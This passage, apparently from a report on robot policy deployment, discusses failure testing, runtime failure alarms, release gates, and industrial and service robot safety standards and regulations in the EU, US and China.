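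Kim then used the results to fit a formula for the friction needed to give a 50% chance of success with an object of a given weight. The required friction coefficient is about 0.56 for a half-kilogram object and about 0.82 for a one-kilogram object. A factory could use such limits to decide which parts to keep away from the robot. But the controller in these trials followed a fixed script, and a learned policy may fail in less regular ways.

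The success rates from a search like this depend on the conditions tested, so they are not estimates for the target settings. The Franka succeeded in 33.3 per cent of trials in the first stage and 63.9 per cent in the second, purely because the second stage used different conditions. To estimate the success rate at its customers' sites, the company must weight the results by how often each condition occurs there, as with the staged cats in the theory section.

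Kim also proposes a release gate that a policy passes only if it meets every requirement, so a fast policy cannot make up for collisions with its speed. The policy must grasp successfully in at least 92 per cent of trials, drop no more than 3 per cent of objects and cause no collisions. It may take at most 10 per cent longer than a baseline and miss at most 20 per cent more grasps. The gate's reliability depends on the number of trials. ROBOGATE's standard test has 68 scenarios, and a policy that completes all 68 without a collision could still have a collision rate of about 4 per cent.

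All seven VLAs that Kim tested scored zero on the 68 scenarios, while the scripted controller succeeded in all of them. One of the seven, a version of GR00T N1.6, had scored 97.65 per cent on simulated LIBERO tasks. Kim, whose company makes ROBOGATE, concludes that academic scores don't predict readiness for industry. That may be right, but these results are weak evidence for it. Both tests were simulations, and they used different tasks as well as different simulators. A mismatch between the models and the test could also plausibly explain why all seven scored zero. Physical trials could help settle this.

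Two other approaches reduce the number of trials needed to search for failures. NVIDIA's RoboLab varies many features of a simulated scene at once, then uses a statistical model to estimate which are most closely associated with failure. Predictive red teaming forecasts whether a policy will succeed in a new setting without running it there. According to Badithela and colleagues, its forecasts have ranked changes to the environment in much the same order as physical trials did. Engineers can use such a ranking to choose which conditions to test first. However, a search will not find failures caused by features it does not include.

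### Warnings while the robot is working

If a robot can detect trouble and stop, a company may release a policy that sometimes fails. The drone warning system of Feldman and colleagues, described in the theory section, compares the drone's current state with the states in which people stopped earlier flights, and sounds an alarm if the distance to the nearest one is below a threshold.

The threshold comes from ranking failures by how isolated they are. Suppose people have flagged 19 failures, and the next failure comes from the same distribution. The method measures the distance from each of the 20 to its nearest neighbour among the others. The new failure is equally likely to have any rank, so it has a 1 in 20 chance of being the most isolated. A threshold that misses the new failure only in that case misses at most 5 per cent of failures on average. With fewer than 19 recorded failures,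 the method can guarantee a 5 per cent miss rate only by raising the alarm in every situation.

A company also has to measure false alarms, because this guarantee doesn't limit them and an alarm that sounded all the time would never miss a failure.

The guarantee also does not hold for kinds of failure absent from the calibration data. Suppose the company records robot failures in a mock flat with no pets, and a fifth of the failures in customers' homes involve cats. If the system detects none of those and misses 5 per cent of the rest, it misses 24 per cent in total (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.05). The records from the mock flat would not show this. Recalibrating with failures from customers' homes would help, but the company would first have to put robots in those homes, with people watching closely.

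*BOKBO* (Singh, Happi and colleagues, 2026) develops a similar safeguard for VLAs that propose several movements and carry out the one a second model rates highest. Sometimes every proposal is unsafe, so BOKBO trains a model to predict unsafe movements and lets the robot decline to act when the predicted risk is too high. In simulation, this cut the share of unsafe actions from 8.6 to 3.1 per cent, while the robot still acted about 80 per cent of the time.

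The researchers set a limit of 5 per cent unsafe actions and tested it on many random splits of their data into training, calibration and test sets. The limit held in 86 per cent of these splits. It applies to the average over many calibrations, so a company that calibrates once could exceed it by chance. Some tasks were also less protected than others. When all tasks shared one threshold, the limit held only 71 per cent of the time for the worst task. With a separate threshold for each task, it held at least 93 per cent of the time, but each task then needs at least 19 calibration cases.

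The policy's own confidence was a poor warning signal. Singh and colleagues produced alternative movements by adding random noise to the original one. The confidence score and the disagreement among the alternatives closely followed the amount of noise added but were almost unrelated to danger. Both signals were somewhat more useful when the alternatives came from the policy's own randomness.

The measured rate of unsafe actions also depended heavily on how the researchers defined "unsafe". When they counted any force above 50 newtons, 45 per cent of actions broke the limit, but expert demonstrations also broke it in 92 per cent of trials with a packet of butter. When they set a limit for each task based on the forces that experts used, the rate fell to 8.6 per cent. A supplier that quotes a rate of unsafe actions therefore needs to state what it counts as unsafe.

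### What safety standards ask about the site

Safety standards affect what a company has to show about the places where its robots will operate. They are not designed to establish that a policy works, because a robot that never completes its task can still be safe.

The main international standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. OEM Magazine's *ISO Publishes New Industrial Robot Safety Standards* describes the 2025 edition as the first major revision since 2011. The new edition has explicit requirements for functional safety, meaning that safety functions such as protective stops work reliably, and also covers cybersecurity and robots that share space with people. Part 1 deals with the robot and Part 2 with the complete application, including the surrounding cell, so whoever installs the robot must assess the risks at the actual workplace. But Kim notes that ISO 10218 gives limited guidance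 on validating learned policies. Even if a policy drops half the parts, a factory might meet the standard with fences, speed limits and emergency stops.

In the United States, ANSI/A3 R15.08-3, a standard published in September 2026, also covers the responsibilities of companies that use mobile robots in their daily operations (Automation World, *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series*, 2026). Including these companies makes sense because a site can change after the supplier leaves.

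ISO 13482 covers robots for homes and shops. Its current edition dates from 2014, and in June 2026 ISO listed the replacement as a final draft awaiting approval. The new edition will cover service robots in personal and commercial use, with requirements based on the conditions under which a robot may touch a person. ISO is also working on a standard for requirements common to industrial and service robots. Its April 2026 draft defines an industrial environment as a workplace that excludes the public or restricts its access. This definition depends on who may be present and has little to do with how varied the place is. A chaotic repair workshop would count as industrial, although it may be harder for a policy to work in than a tidy shop.

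UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020 and aimed mainly at self-driving vehicles, requires the developer to produce a safety case: a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. It sets no pass mark or required number of test miles. A household robot company that adopted this approach would have to define which homes the robot is for and explain why its tests represent them. If every test flat had level floors and no children, an assessor could identify that difference from real homes as a weakness in the argument. The argument would still depend on the quality of the evidence the company had collected.

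In *Deployment intelligence for physical AI*, Panasonic researcher Ando warns that updating a policy can put an old safety case out of date. Ando also argues that the description of a robot's working environment should include staff routines, network quality and the limits of what the policy understands. A hospital robot with a correct map of the building may still be unable to deliver anything because the lifts are full.

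### The European Union and China

In the European Union, a new Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It covers software, autonomous systems and AI as well as traditional hazards, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*. Some machines with AI would also have had to meet the AI Act's full requirements for high-risk systems, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted on 8 July 2026 and now in force, changed this to avoid overlapping rules.

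*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* requires the European Commission to write the AI Act's relevant high-risk requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The rules most relevant to curated sites are in the AI Act's high-risk section, which requires test data to be sufficiently representative and to take account of the particular setting where the system will be used. It also requires developers to test against measures and thresholds set in advance. A company that tested only in its own mock flat might struggle to meet the first requirement. However, the Machinery Regulation may apply without these additions for about a year and a half.

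The new requirements will also cover only some robots. They apply to AI that the AI Act classes as high-risk and that is either a safety component of a machine or itself a product under the regulation. EUROGIP's examples of AI that affects safety include anti-collision devices and vision systems that detect people. A policy for picking up cups is less clearly covered if a conventional controller limits the arm's speed and force.

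China has started with standards for testing and data. People's Daily's *具身智能领域首份行业标准发布* (2026) reports that the first industry standard for embodied AI, YD/T 6770-2026, was due to take effect on 1 June. The standard gives common rules for setting up test environments, building a library of tasks, running the tests and calculating scores, in simulation and in physical settings. These make companies' results easier to compare, but whether the results predict performance at customers' sites still depends on the environments and tasks in the test.

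A second standard, YD/T 6771-2026, covers the quality of datasets. More than 40 organisations drafted it, and Xinhua reported in September that it would take effect on 1 November. The standard is clearly needed. *具身智能训练场研究报告* (2026), from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, cites a finding by Alibaba's Qwen team that 81 per cent of the recordings from one type of arm in the RoboMIND dataset failed a check on whether the commands matched the robot's movements. Fixing such errors should produce better policies, but accurate recordings still cover only one setting if they are all made at the same table.

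The academy recognises this problem too, and criticises training grounds for concentrating on tasks that are easy to record and show, such as folding towels, and for using only a few kinds of table, object and arrangement in tasks like tidying. Some training grounds sell their data without checking whether a policy trained on it works. A draft standard, 2026-0074T-YD, would give training grounds up to five stars for their scenarios, equipment, data, management and risk control. For those that serve several industries, it would also consider how well their data helps robots generalise across scenarios. If assessors measure this in the training ground's own rooms, it could earn a high rating without anyone testing its policies elsewhere.

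### Release thresholds

The public targets closest to release criteria mostly cover a single workplace or don't specify the number of sites. Figure's targets at BMW applied to one job in one factory. Robotera's co-founder wants a score of about 70 out of 100 before a robot starts work, but doesn't specify how many sites the score should cover. Ando suggests a more complete sequence, where the company tests at one site, moves the system to another, and tests again after each update and under difficult conditions such as a lost network connection. Researchers who can't run all these tests should report which ones they left out.

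The Beijing municipal government's form for real-scene training contains the most specific example. Its sample entry requires the robot to plug in battery connectors with 99 per cent success and to recognise the parts correctly at least 98 per cent of the time, but it doesn't state how many trials the robot needs to pass. To show a 99 per cent success rate with 95 per cent confidence, the robot would have to succeed 299 times in a row, which would take about 75 minutes at the required 15 seconds per attempt.

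The next step in the sample entry is to have ten robots by November 2026, with the system copied to similar stations in the same organisation. A perfect run at the first station would show little about the other nine if their lighting, cables or connectors differ. The company can test every station, so it doesn't need to choose a random sample. Repeating the 75-minute test at all ten would take about twelve and a half hours of robot time.
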